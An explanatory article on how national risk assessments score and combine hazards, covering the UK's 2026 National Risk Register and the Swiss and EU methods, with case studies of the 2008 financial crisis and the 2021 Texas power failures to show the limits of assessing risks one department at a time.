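# National Risk Assessments: Why Risks That Cross Disciplines Are Hard to Assess, and How Governments Combine Them

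## What is a national risk assessment?

A national risk assessment is a government's comparison of the main dangers to a country, such as floods, pandemics, power failures, cyberattacks and attacks by other states. The government scores each danger on the same scales for likelihood and impact (how much harm it would do). The resulting list is a risk register. The UK government counts 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

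Governments compare risks because they cannot prepare equally for everything. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection, in its *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026), says it compares hazards as objectively as possible because resources are limited. The European Commission's *Risk Assessment and Mapping Guidelines for Disaster Management* (2010) limited national assessments to risks severe enough to involve the national government in the response, which excludes traffic accidents even though they kill people every day.

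### The basic terms

Suppose a river runs through a town and has a 1 per cent chance each year of rising two metres above its banks. The flood is a hazard, meaning an event or process that can cause harm. Hazards can also be man-made, such as an explosion at a chemical works or a cyberattack. Specialists describe a hazard by its strength and by how often that strength occurs in a given place. For this flood they would give both the two metres and the 1 per cent, because a half-metre flood would happen more often.

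Exposure means the people, property and services that the hazard could reach. In this town, 2,000 homes and an electricity substation stand on the low ground. The homes are worth €200,000 each, or €400 million in all. Vulnerability is how badly a hazard of a given strength would harm what is exposed, and analysts often express it as a fraction. If two metres of water would destroy a quarter of the homes' value, the loss would be €100 million. People also differ in vulnerability. The UK government points out that age, poor mobility and poverty make it harder to leave or protect a home, and that tenants may have no right to fit flood barriers or raise the power sockets.

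The United Nations defines these terms in much the same way, according to PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk*. Separating them is useful because each can change while the others stay the same. A new housing estate on the flood plain raises exposure even if the river is no more likely to flood. The European Commission notes that good public advice can reduce deaths in a heatwave by lowering vulnerability.

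Likelihood is the chance that a scenario happens at least once in a stated period, so it depends on how long that period is. A flood with a 1 per cent chance of happening each year has about a 4.9 per cent chance of happening at least once in five years, because avoiding it takes five flood-free years in a row (1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049). The UK government looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards but only two years ahead for deliberate attacks, reasoning that malicious threats change much faster.

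Impact is the harm the scenario would do, and the €100 million is just the part with an obvious price. The flood might also drown people, and it might cut off power for weeks once water reaches the substation. British officials score impact in seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, public behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The European Commission's guidelines use three groups instead. Human impact is the number of people killed, severely injured or ill, or permanently displaced. Economic and environmental impact is a sum in euros. Political and social impact, which includes public anxiety and damage to democratic institutions, is scored on a five-point scale.

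Risk combines the consequences of an event with its likelihood. In the simplest case, one multiplies the two, so a 1 per cent yearly chance of losing €100 million is an average loss of €1 million a year. The European Commission gives the example of a storm that does €10 million of damage every year and another that does €350 million of damage once in 35 years. Both average €10 million a year, and the Commission treats them as the same risk. They are very different for people planning an emergency service, because a town may cope with the small storm every year but be overwhelmed by the large one.

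A risk matrix keeps that difference visible. It is a grid that places each risk by its likelihood score and its impact score. The British grid has five rows and five columns, and its likelihood scores stand for these chances:

| Score | Chance within the assessment period |
|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | above 25% |

Each one-point rise in the likelihood score makes a risk roughly five times as likely. The flood in the example, at 4.9 per cent, would score 3. In the 2026 register, a pandemic from an unknown pathogen scores 4 for likelihood and 5, "catastrophic", for impact. A national power failure also scores 5 for impact, but the government considers it much less likely. One fault of a single grid is that it puts deaths, money and political damage on one axis. The European Commission advised governments to consider drawing a separate grid for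 each.

### Choosing a scenario

A hazard such as "river flooding" covers everything from a wet cellar to a flooded city, so nobody can give it one likelihood and one impact. The European Commission uses Hurricane Katrina, which struck the American Gulf coast in 2005, to show how quickly the possibilities multiply. The damage depended on whether certain dykes would hold, and the chance of that depended on the height of the water and other things that nobody knew beforehand. No government can work through every such possibility for every danger to its country, so assessors choose scenarios, each of which describes one way an event could unfold. The British scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that leaves people without electricity and telecommunications for several weeks.

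Experts need a common rule for choosing which scenarios to assess, or their results can't be compared. If flood engineers describe the sort of flood they see every ten years, while epidemiologists describe the deadliest pandemic they can think of, the pandemic will look far worse. If the engineers instead chose a burst dam and the epidemiologists a bad winter of influenza, the order might well be reversed, even though the dangers themselves would be the same.

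Britain assesses each risk using a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk once highly unlikely extremes are left out. According to an internal method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), the department responsible for assessing each risk, called the risk owner, had to specify a "challenging yet plausible" scenario so that officials could assess and compare all the risks consistently. The scenarios are meant for planning, and the UKHSA, the country's health security agency, stresses that its own do not predict what is most likely to happen.

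Under this definition, experts must judge how unlikely an extreme has to be before they exclude it, and two careful experts could draw the line in different places. The European Commission called the remaining uncertainties of this approach "immense" and proposed a numerical minimum standard. Governments were to consider at least every significant hazard of a strength that occurs on average at least once a century, if it could affect more than 50 people, cost more than €100 million and have serious political or social effects. They were also to consider rarer events, such as volcanic eruptions and tsunamis, if the likely damage exceeded 0.6 per cent of gross national income. Where damage above the threshold was likely more than once in ten years, governments were to describe at least three scenarios of different strengths.

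Switzerland defines three scenarios of increasing severity for each hazard. For earthquakes, the "significant" scenario has a magnitude of about 5.5, the "major" one about 6.5 and the "extreme" one about 7.0. The Federal Office for Civil Protection assesses only the major scenario in detail, so that it can place all hazards on one diagram. The office describes this scenario as serious but says worse could happen in Switzerland. A major scenario is therefore milder than a worst case, and Swiss and British scores are not directly comparable.

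Whatever the rule for choosing a scenario, the likelihood must be for that scenario and not for the hazard in general. ISO 31010, an international standard on techniques for assessing risk, states this explicitly. In the town by the river, a half-metre flood might have a 10 per cent chance of happening each year. Combining that figure with the €100 million loss from the two-metre flood would overstate the risk tenfold.

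### The secret assessment and the public register

The United Kingdom's full comparison of risks is a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The UK government (2025) describes it as its single authoritative statement of the most serious acute risks to the country and its interests overseas. Acute risks are discrete, time-limited events that require an emergency response. A separate document, the Chronic Risks Analysis, covers slow problems such as climate change and antimicrobial resistance, although risk owners must also show how these problems make acute risks worse.

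The National Risk Register is the public version of the UK government's classified risk assessment (Cabinet Office, *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan*, 2026). The government published the newest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The 2023 edition was the first to be based directly on the classified assessment, and the government withheld information from it only for specific reasons, such as national security or commercial confidentiality.

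The government leaves some highly sensitive risks out of the public register, or does not list them individually, so a risk missing from the register may still be in the assessment. Outsiders can only partly check the government's work from the published scores, because the evidence behind a score can stay secret.

### Three steps, and the people who use the results

Most European assessments follow the vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which divides risk assessment into three steps.

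- Risk identification is the work of finding, recognising and describing risks. It ends with a list. The European Commission thought 50 to 100 scenarios feasible for a country's first attempt.
- Risk analysis establishes how large each risk is, which in a national assessment means estimating likelihood and impact.
- Risk evaluation compares the result with criteria that someone has set, in order to decide whether the risk is acceptable or tolerable.

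The town lists the two-metre flood during identification, arrives at the 1 per cent and the €100 million during analysis, and decides during evaluation whether it can accept that risk. Building a flood wall comes later, as part of risk management, a wider process that begins with setting the context and ends with treating the risks. Some countries divide the work differently. Switzerland also has three steps, but its experts estimate damage and likelihood in the step called "risk evaluation".

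Evaluation is partly political, because no measurement can settle how much risk a country should accept. The choices of scenarios and criteria are partly political too. Lidén (2021), in *National Risk Assessments*, describes a 2012 study of the British, Dutch and Swiss assessments by the political scientists Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty. They objected that governments presented the results as objective and left out the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty behind them.

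The main users are the officials who plan for emergencies. The British government uses its assessment to plan for floods, pandemics, terrorist attacks and armed conflict. Local resilience forums, where emergency services, councils and other public bodies plan together, also use the classified version, according to the Cabinet Office. The public register is for businesses and voluntary organisations with a role in emergency planning. A hospital, for instance, can look up how long a power cut it should prepare for. In Switzerland, the readers are mainly federal experts and the emergency teams of the cantons and communes, who also use the scenarios in training and exercises.

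Much of this planning is for consequences that many risks share. A flood, a cyberattack and a storm can each leave a city without electricity, and the same generators help in all three cases. According to the European Commission, an agreed list also gives departments a common basis for their priorities, which makes it easier for them to resist planning for whichever disaster has most recently been in the news.

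### History

Switzerland produced two early civil protection risk analyses, KATANOS in 1995 and KATARISK in 2003. According to Lidén, the British and Dutch governments introduced the pioneering public national risk assessments in 2007 and 2008, as European security policy widened from military defence to protecting civilians against all kinds of danger. Switzerland began its first full national analysis in 2008, building on its two earlier studies and on foreign work, including the British and Dutch assessments. It first applied the new method in a 2012 report and now revises the analysis every five years. The 2025 edition involved 265 experts from government, industry and universities.

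The European Union made national risk assessments compulsory for its members. In November 2009 the member governments, meeting in the Council, asked for guidelines to make their assessments easier to compare, and the European Commission issued them in December 2010. The guidelines drew on existing work in Britain, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, France, the United States, Australia and Canada, but left out armed conflict and terrorist threats. *Decision No 1313/2013/EU* (2013) required every member state to assess its risks and to send the Commission a summary by 22 December 2015 and every three years after that. The summaries were to exclude any information whose disclosure would harm the state's essential security interests. The Union amended the law in 2019, and the Commission's *Reporting Guidelines on Disaster Risk Management* (2019) gave 31 December 2020 as the date for the first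 summaries under the new rules. The three-year cycle still applied in 2025. The Commission said that year that the reports also covered each country's capability to manage its risks, and its priority measures against cross-border dangers and unlikely events with very large impacts.

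## Why does assessing risks one discipline at a time go wrong?

Most national risk assessments begin with separate estimates. Health officials estimate the risk of a pandemic, energy officials the risk of a power failure, and the security services the risk of a terrorist attack. Someone then puts the results on one list. Assessing each risk separately, within its own discipline or department, is called siloed assessment. It can fail because risks affect each other, because disciplines measure different things in different ways, and because no department is responsible for some of the harm. All three problems contributed to the financial crisis of 2008 and to the failure of power, gas and water supplies in Texas in February 2021. Siloed assessment was not the only cause of either disaster, and it works well for many risks.

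### Dependence between risks

Two risks are dependent if one occurring makes the other more or less likely. Suppose that each year a country has a 1 per cent chance of a severe storm and a 1 per cent chance of a long national power failure. Either alone would cost €10 billion. Together they would cost €40 billion, because pumps and telephones would stop working just when people most needed them.

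If the storm and the power failure are independent, the chance of both in the same year is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years on average. Now suppose the storm can bring down power lines, so that the chance of a power failure in a storm year is 20 per cent. The chance of both is then 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002, or once in 500 years. The overall chance of a power failure is still 1 per cent, but a fifth of the failures now happen in storm years.

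| | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the storm alone | 0.99% | 0.80% |
| Yearly chance of the power failure alone | 0.99% | 0.80% |
| Yearly chance of both | 0.01% | 0.20% |
| Expected annual loss | €0.202 billion | €0.240 billion |

The expected annual loss (the average loss per year) rises by less than a fifth, but the €40 billion loss becomes 20 times more likely. Its chance of occurring within fifty years rises from about 0.5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent. An official who looked only at the average would see little reason to change anything, but one who had to keep enough money in reserve for the worst year would see a much greater risk.

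The meteorologist and the power engineer each reported 1 per cent, and both figures are correct in either column. The columns differ because of the 20 per cent, which neither expert had any reason to estimate. Checking each expert's work more carefully would therefore not reveal the problem.

The extra harm from two disasters happening together matters as well as the extra likelihood that they will. If the storm and the power failure together cost only €20 billion, the sum of their separate costs, the expected annual loss would be €0.20 billion however closely the two were linked. Dependence would still concentrate the losses in fewer, worse years. In the table, it lowers the chance of a year with at least one of the two disasters from 1.99 to 1.80 per cent.

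Measurements of typhoons in South Korea show the same pattern. *Assessing the Risks of Typhoon-Induced Multi-Hazards in South Korea* (Liu and Bensi, 2025) examines storm surge, wind and rain at several places on the coast. For each hazard, Liu and Bensi calculated the level that typhoons exceed once in ten years on average. At Wando, on the south coast, these levels were a surge of 0.94 metres, a wind of 19.1 metres per second and 166 millimetres of rain in a day. They estimated that a typhoon exceeds all three levels about once in 23 years, compared with about once in 1,000 years if the hazards were independent.

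The links were much weaker at Busan, where the equivalent figure was 116 years. So even for the same three hazards in the same country, assessors can't assume that links found in one town will be as strong in another. Busan also exceeded at least one of its three levels more often than Wando did, every 3.75 years compared with every 4.75, because its hazards were less likely to exceed their levels together. Liu and Bensi had usable records only from 2012 onwards, and they warn that such a short period limits the accuracy of estimates for rare events.

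Specialists can also miss links within their own discipline. According to *Multi-Hazard Bayesian Hierarchical Model for Damage Prediction* (2025), volcano assessments consider falling ash but sometimes neglect the mudflows, hot gas currents and toxic gases that can come with it. Climate change can also cause extremes that used to be unrelated to coincide, according to *Unravelling compound risks of hydrological extremes in a changing climate* (2024). The old practice of multiplying their probabilities then underestimates the chance that they occur together.

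### Different units, periods and standards of evidence

Suppose a government knew about every link. It would still have trouble adding up its experts' results.

A flood hydrologist typically uses decades of river measurements to estimate the height that the river has a 1 per cent chance of reaching in any year, and can test the method against past floods. The estimate is in metres of water, and engineers can convert it into a financial loss by counting the buildings that would flood.

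An epidemiologist assessing the risk of a new pandemic has few past pandemics to learn from, and the pathogen may not exist yet. Much of the assessment therefore rests on assumptions about how easily the disease would spread and what share of infected people it would kill. The epidemiologist then estimates infections and deaths, usually over a period of months.

An intelligence analyst assessing the risk of an attack on the railways works from fragmentary, secret reports about what particular people want and can do. The analyst may conclude that an attack is "likely" within a year, with "moderate confidence", and few outsiders can check that judgment. Unlike a river, an attacker can also respond to being watched. If the government guards the stations, the attacker may choose an airport instead.

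The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) examined this difference for the US Congress. The department was responsible for both terrorism and natural disasters, and it broke risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence. The review committee thought this framework sound. But intelligent attackers look for weak points, which makes the three depend on each other, so analysts can't estimate them separately and multiply. The committee judged the department's models of natural hazards to be near the state of the art, with extensive data behind them and tests against real events. It found none of the department's other methods adequate yet for supporting decisions, because nobody had tested whether they were valid and reliable.

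The committee wrote that combining such different risks on one common metric was "not a practical goal" and would probably be inaccurate or misleading. It recommended comparing risks side by side in their own units. The same objection applies to national risk assessments, which put floods and attacks on the same grid. Governments can answer that a band such as "1–5 per cent" implies much less precision than a single number, and that most of them score deaths, money and other harms separately before combining them. This answer is only partly convincing, because two risks with the same score look equally well founded on the grid even if one score comes from sixty years of measurements and the other from an afternoon's discussion.

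Risks are also hard to compare when their likelihoods cover different periods. Britain assesses the likelihood of attacks over two years and of floods over five. An attack and a flood that each have a 5 per cent chance within their own period appear in the same row of the grid, but the attack has a yearly chance of about 2.5 per cent and the flood about 1 per cent. A reader who overlooked the different periods would misjudge which was more likely next year.

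### Harm that no department owns

Suppose one department is responsible for the storm in the earlier example and another for the power failure, and each prepares for a loss of €10 billion. If both strike together, the country loses €40 billion, so €20 billion of the harm appears in neither department's plans. With the 20 per cent link, this extra harm averages €40 million a year, which is the difference between the true expected loss of €240 million and the €200 million the departments would get by adding their estimates.

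Even a department that understood the link might do little about it. Stronger power lines would cost the energy department money, but much of the benefit would go to the departments responsible for hospitals, water and transport, which have separate budgets. Pandemics raise the same difficulty. Health officials assess the disease, but schools and businesses bear much of the harm, as COVID-19 showed. Borders add to the difficulty. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre, in *Cross-border and emerging risks in Europe*, called for an integrated approach to risks that spread between countries, and the European Union has acknowledged that it lacks an integrated assessment.

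A danger can go unaddressed even when someone knows about it, because that person may work in an office with no power to act on it, and the office that has the power may never have asked.

### The financial crisis of 2008

Before the crisis, banks turned large numbers of American home loans into securities. An asset-backed security gives investors a claim on the payments from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a similar claim on a pool of debts, which can themselves be asset-backed securities. Credit rating agencies, which assess how likely a borrower is to default, graded both.

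In *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2011) drew on 87 interviews to study how credit rating agencies evaluated mortgage securities and collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). He found that the two kinds of security had very similar structures, but that separate groups within the agencies evaluated them and had developed different practices. When banks began to build CDOs out of mortgage securities, the agencies evaluated the product in two separate stages.

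Pooling loans protects investors as long as borrowers default for unrelated reasons, such as illness or divorce. A nationwide fall in house prices can make thousands of them default together. The risks are linked, as with the storm and the power failure but on a much larger scale, and misjudging the link does most damage to the securities that look safest. American house prices peaked in 2006, and defaults on risky mortgages were rising by the middle of 2007. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, credit became scarce around the world. *The Credit Rating Crisis*, published by the American economic research organisation NBER, reports that financial institutions had written down more than half a trillion dollars by early 2009. More than $200 billion of this came from CDOs backed by such securities, after severe downgrades. The poor ratings may also have had causes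 other than how the agencies were organised, since banks could shop among them for the most generous rating.

On 5 November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II visited the London School of Economics and asked why nobody had seen the financial crisis coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, gathered 33 people from universities, banks, government and the press on 17 June 2009 to discuss her question. The economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy sent her a summary on 22 July.

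According to *The Global Financial Crisis* (Besley and Hennessy, 2009), many people had foreseen a crisis, but nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, had repeatedly warned that markets were underpricing risk, and the Bank of England had also issued warnings. One large British bank reputedly employed 4,000 risk managers. But most calculations covered only "slices of financial activity", and the people making them often lost sight of the whole. Everyone seemed to be doing their own job properly, and often well by the usual measures. Together their decisions produced a set of connected imbalances "over which no single authority had jurisdiction". Besley and Hennessy thought people might have been right to see the individual risks as small, even though the risk to the whole system was vast.

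Besley and Hennessy also described how this happened inside government. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee had a mandate to keep inflation low and had succeeded, so its main indicator showed no problem. A second letter, *Financial and Economic Horizon-scanning* (2010), quoted the view that the Bank had concentrated on monetary policy and cut back its work on financial stability. According to the same view, the Treasury, which was ultimately responsible for bringing everything together, also missed the danger.

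The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors the world economy for its member governments, had a similar problem. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the IMF's internal watchdog, the Independent Evaluation Office, examined the IMF's work from 2004 to 2007. The IMF publishes two main reports, one on the world economy and one on financial stability. The financial stability report identified some of the risks that later materialised, though only in general terms, but the world economy report and the IMF's advice to the countries with the largest financial centres did not reflect them. In one survey, almost half of the respondents from the departments that advise countries said they seldom or never used the financial stability report. The Evaluation Office described a "culture clash" between macroeconomists and financial specialists. The economists'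 favoured model included money and asset markets only in the most rudimentary way, so they could not easily use what the specialists knew. Lack of data was not the main problem, since the IMF was able to estimate the financial sector's losses in April 2008 without any new information.

It is harder to say how much of the failure came from silos. The evaluators also blamed groupthink, excessive deference to the governments of rich countries, and a fear among staff that dissent could "ruin one's career". They admitted weighing these factors by subjective judgement. Besley and Hennessy described a long boom in which households, bankers and governments all had reasons not to look too closely. Other critics rejected the idea of a failure of collective imagination. A rival letter, *A Better Letter to the Queen*, published by Progressive Economics in 2009, blamed an economics profession that had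 become arrogant, narrow and closed-minded.

If that is right, joining up the departments would have achieved little, since people who share a mistaken belief will confirm it to each other even when they work in different departments. The evidence from the IMF supports the more limited claim that one part of the organisation had some of the necessary knowledge, which did not reach another part that needed it. This doesn't establish whether anyone would have acted on that knowledge.

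### Texas, February 2021

In the second week of February 2021, Arctic air moved south over Texas and stayed for days. Temperatures in Dallas fell to about −13 °C. More than 4.5 million people in the state lost electricity, some of them for four days. At least 210 people died, most of them because of the power failures, from causes including cold and carbon monoxide poisoning. Burst pipes and low water pressure left more than 14 million people under orders to boil water. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas put the state's economic losses at $80 billion to $130 billion. These figures come from *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021), the official inquiry by FERC, the federal energy regulator, and NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid.

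The grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), had assessed the coming winter. In its harshest scenario, demand reached 67,208 megawatts while an unusually high number of power stations, with a combined capacity of 13,953 megawatts, were out of service. ERCOT expected to have 1,352 megawatts to spare even then. That winter, an average of 34,000 megawatts was unavailable for more than two days. Without the blackouts and other cuts, demand would have peaked at an estimated 76,819 megawatts, far more than ERCOT could supply.

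The cold caused all of this at once. It raised the demand for heating while freezing equipment at power stations and icing up wind turbines. It also froze gas wells, because gas comes out of the ground with water in it. Texas relied on gas for about half of its generating capacity, and at its lowest point, gas production in the state was 70 per cent below the January average. Yet NERC had assumed in its winter assessment that gas-fired stations without guaranteed supplies would be able to run at full capacity. In the neighbouring grid to the north, the Southwest Power Pool, gas shortages put more than half of the expected gas-fired capacity out of action. The electricity planners had in effect treated the gas supply as fixed, although the same weather threatened both the gas supply and the power stations.

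At 1.20 a.m. on 15 February ERCOT began ordering blackouts to keep supply and demand in balance. At one point its operators had nine minutes to prevent about 17,000 megawatts of power stations from disconnecting automatically, which could have blacked out the entire grid. The blackouts saved the grid but cut off electricity to gas wells and processing plants, which further reduced the gas reaching the power stations. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. A chain like this, in which one failure causes others, is called a cascading risk.

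FERC and NERC reported that ERCOT "did not anticipate" this effect. ERCOT decided how much demand to cut, but local electricity companies chose which circuits to switch off. These companies had lists of critical users to spare, such as hospitals, but most of the gas facilities that the inquiry surveyed were not on them. The state's gas regulator had a form for requesting protection, but it excluded "field services", which may have deterred gas producers from applying. Power stations could lose their fuel under this arrangement without anyone being careless. The omission is still striking, because an official inquiry into a cold spell in 2011 had already named blackouts as one of the three main causes of lost gas production.

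The feedback between electricity and gas made the crisis worse, but the cold did most of the damage by hitting both at the same time. Of the gas-fired units that had trouble getting fuel, 60 per cent had already failed or lost output by 14 February, before any blackout began. Freezing and bad weather caused 58 per cent of the fall in gas production in the region, and loss of electricity caused a little over a fifth. Some of those power losses came from storm damage to power lines, and FERC and NERC could not separate their effect from that of the blackouts.

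Some of the power station outages came from poor protection against cold, which a better model of the links between gas and power would not have fixed. Freezing was the largest single cause of the outages, at 44 per cent, and 81 per cent of the freezing outages happened at temperatures the unit's design should have allowed for. Federal investigators had recommended better protection against cold after the 2011 event. In Texas and the grid area to its east, more than 40 per cent of the owners and operators the inquiry questioned had not adopted specific recommendations.

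Connections could also help. The two neighbouring grids imported almost 13,000 megawatts from regions further east where the weather was less severe, and had to cut at most a combined 3,418 megawatts of demand. ERCOT could import little more than 1,000 megawatts and had to cut 20,000 megawatts of demand.

Texas changed the law that June. It created a council where the gas and electricity industries would meet, and a committee of officials from both sides to map the electricity supply chain and update the map every year. It also required the two regulators to agree on which gas facilities counted as critical. These measures were meant to improve coordination between institutions, while separate rules covered insulation and inspections.

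### When specialised assessment works

Governments still assess risks one discipline at a time for good reasons. The flood and earthquake models that impressed the National Research Council rest on historical records and physics. A group of generalists couldn't build them, because the work takes people who have spent years on one subject. In Texas, more attention to ordinary cold-weather engineering might have kept more power on than any study of how risks interact.

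Specialisation also makes it clear who is responsible. When one department owns a risk, ministers know whom to question if the estimate turns out badly wrong. That is not obvious when ten departments have negotiated the figure. The IMF's evaluators listed unclear responsibility, as well as silos, among the causes of its failure. Removing internal boundaries without deciding who answers for each judgement could easily make that problem worse.

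Many risks have little to do with each other. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (2020), a study of earthquake and flood insurance for Italian homes, added the expected losses from the two hazards. It found so few reports of both striking together that it treated the probability as close to zero. Adding the losses would overstate the total if the two hazards together did less damage than the sum of each alone, for example if a flood reached a house that an earthquake had already destroyed. *FL-MHSM* (2026), which mapped flood and landslide susceptibility in Nepal and the Indian state of Kerala, found that the places most susceptible to floods were mostly not those most susceptible to landslides.

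Examining every link between risks would be impossible anyway. Britain's 87 risks form 3,741 pairs and 105,995 groups of three. Few of these combinations have happened, so experts would have to guess most of the numbers. The National Research Council criticised an American model of biological terrorism for requiring many more expert estimates than limited knowledge of the subject could support.

The storm example shows roughly when it is safe to ignore a link. Adding the separate estimates gives an expected annual loss of €0.20 billion. The storm would have to raise the chance of the power failure from 1 per cent to 10 per cent to make that figure 10 per cent too low. An official who needs only the average, perhaps to set an insurance premium, can therefore ignore quite strong links. Ignoring them is not safe for someone planning for the €40 billion disaster, because doubling the chance of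 a power failure in a storm year doubles the chance of that disaster.

Past records are a poor guide to which case applies. Even with the 20 per cent link, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the storm and the power failure would not coincide in a given century. The absence of joint disasters, on which the Italian study relied, is therefore weak evidence that two hazards are unrelated. It is stronger evidence when nobody can think of a way for one to cause the other or for something else to cause both. Assuming no link was reasonable for earthquakes and river floods, but never for gas and electricity in Texas, where each industry needed the other to operate and both had equipment that could freeze.

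The National Research Council was more hopeful about combining risks later, when a government compares possible investments. A single measure might reduce the harm from both natural disasters and terrorism, and analysts could then add up its benefits without first deciding how many floods equal one attack.

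## How does a government put an assessment together, step by step?

In Britain, the department that deals with a danger from day to day also assesses it, and the Cabinet Office coordinates the work. The loss of drinking water is a useful example because the government recently reassessed it. In 2026 it raised the impact score for "water infrastructure failure or loss of drinking water" to 5, the maximum, and the risk is now in the same cell of the matrix as a pandemic.

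### Choosing what to assess

Officials first draw up a list of risks to assess. The Cabinet Office consults experts from the UK government and the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, along with scientists, independent experts and practitioners. According to the older method paper published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, a proposed risk could be described too specifically for anyone to complete the assessment, or there could be too little evidence. The failure of one pumping station would probably be too specific. A danger that has never occurred might have too little evidence, however serious it was. Departments had to agree on the list before the owners made any estimates.

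The list doesn't have to be complete. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 register, describes the aim as a representative range of risks, which planners can use to prepare for consequences whatever their cause. For example, the 2026 register has one entry for accidental failure of water supplies (number 38) and a new one for cyberattacks on water infrastructure, which the government added after reports of attacks on water companies. Either may leave people without water, but officials need different evidence to estimate how likely each is.

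### The owner, the scenario and the scores

Each risk goes to a lead government department, which becomes its owner. For water in England, this is the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs. The Cabinet Office reasons that the department already responsible for a subject has the most relevant expertise, contacts and powers. The lead department is also in charge of planning, response and recovery.

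The owner then writes the reasonable worst-case scenario with advice from experts. For a loss of water supply, it has to decide how many people are affected and for how long, and these choices largely determine the score. A small interruption needs only bottled water and a repair crew. The UK government warns that a failure affecting hundreds of thousands of customers, or lasting for weeks or months, could overwhelm the usual response, and that officials might then consider moving people to places that still had water. Hospitals, schools and care homes would struggle, although tanker deliveries might keep them open.

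If one scenario can't represent a risk, the owner adds another. The Cabinet Office allows this when a second scenario would cause substantially different harm or need significantly different planning. Flooding has separate scenarios for the coast, rivers and surface water.

The owner then estimates how likely the scenario is within five years and scores its harm in each of the seven dimensions. Those seven scores together produce one impact score. For a deliberate attack, the Cabinet Office weighs the attacker's intent against their capability and the target's vulnerability. Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions behind the analysis and outside events that could change the result.

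The register shows this uncertainty as lines extending from a risk's position on the matrix. One new risk in 2026 is "digital resilience failure", an outage of widely used computer systems. Its likelihood ranges from 1 per cent to more than 25 per cent and its impact from moderate to catastrophic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, so the range covers nine of the matrix's 25 cells.

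The impact score for losing drinking water rose because further analysis found much worse effects on essential services than the government had expected. The higher score is not evidence that the pipes and pumps are in worse condition. A score can rise from one edition of the register to another because officials understand a risk better, even if the danger itself has stayed the same.

Officials also revise entries after disasters in other countries. The 2026 entry for a national power failure takes account of the blackout in Spain and Portugal in 2025, which followed a surge in voltage. The government discussed that blackout in its response to a report on the North Hyde substation failure by NESO, the national electricity system operator. It described the blackout as a complex series of cascading events with no single cause, and concluded that Britain's grid was highly resilient to those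 factors. The register still rates the likelihood of a national failure as low.

### Challenge from outside experts

Panels of experts from industry, charities, universities, local organisations and government review the owners' work. An independent chair leads each panel. For the 2023 register, some panels covered one theme, such as cyber risks. Others covered one kind of impact across many risks, such as damage to the environment or disruption to essential services. Another group examined the effects on vulnerable people.

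The panels that each cover a single kind of impact help compare risks that departments have assessed separately. Water officials may know exactly what happens when a treatment works fails, and energy officials what happens when a substation fails, but neither group is well placed to judge whether a week without water deserves the same score as a week without power. A panel can consider that question because it sees both assessments.

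The Cabinet Office lists the experts' tasks as adding to or clarifying the owner's information, pointing out uncertainty, helping to resolve inconsistent impact scores, improving how the owner describes the impact, and identifying long-term trends. Its list does not include setting the score. The panels can embarrass a department that has scored a risk badly, but the department still owns the assessment.

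The government has recently given more attention to who would suffer most. In November 2025 it issued new guidance to departments on how crises affect vulnerable people, and it has built a tool that estimates, for selected risks, how many people would suffer disproportionately. A panel reviewed the tool, and officials tested it in a national pandemic exercise.

### What the 2026 register contains

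The 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and eight linked scenarios, or 95 entries in all. The linked scenarios seem to be alternative versions of the same risk rather than chains in which one risk causes another, so the word "linked" is a little misleading. The matrix in the government's guide uses letters to label different versions of a risk, such as 53a, 53b and 53c for the three kinds of flood. Five risks have 13 lettered versions between them, eight more than if each had only one, which matches the number of linked scenarios.

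The matrix itself has only 73 entries:

| Impact score | Entries on the 2026 matrix |
|---|---|
| 5 (catastrophic) | 6 |
| 4 (significant) | 20 |
| 3 (moderate) | 29 |
| 2 (limited) | 16 |
| 1 (minor) | 2 |

Of the catastrophic risks, those with the highest impact score, the loss of drinking water and a pandemic are the two most likely, each with a likelihood of 5–25 per cent. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from BCI, a professional body for people who plan for disruptions to business, therefore calls them the most severe risks in the register.

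Secrecy probably explains most of the 22 missing entries. In 2023 the Cabinet Office combined some of the most sensitive risks into groups and plotted each group at the average of its members' scores. This protects details that an attacker could use, but it can understate the chance that at least one of the grouped risks happens. If a group contains one attack with a 15 per cent chance (a score of 4) and another with a 0.6 per cent chance (a score of 2), the average score is 3, which represents a chance of 1–5 per cent. But the chance that one or both attacks happen is at least 15 per cent, which would score 4.

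The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) announced seven new risks, although the government's documents together name eight new entries. Three are cyberattacks, on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. A fourth, digital resilience failure, draws on the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike stopped computers around the world. A fifth is disruption to data infrastructure without an attack. The other three are serious disruption of criminal justice, an accident that damages the country's main gas pipelines, and interference in the democratic process, which includes attacks on election systems, intimidation of candidates or voters, and leaks of hacked information.

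The government also removed the risk of disruption to Russian gas supplies from the register, because Britain now relies less on Russian gas.

### From periodic rounds to rolling updates

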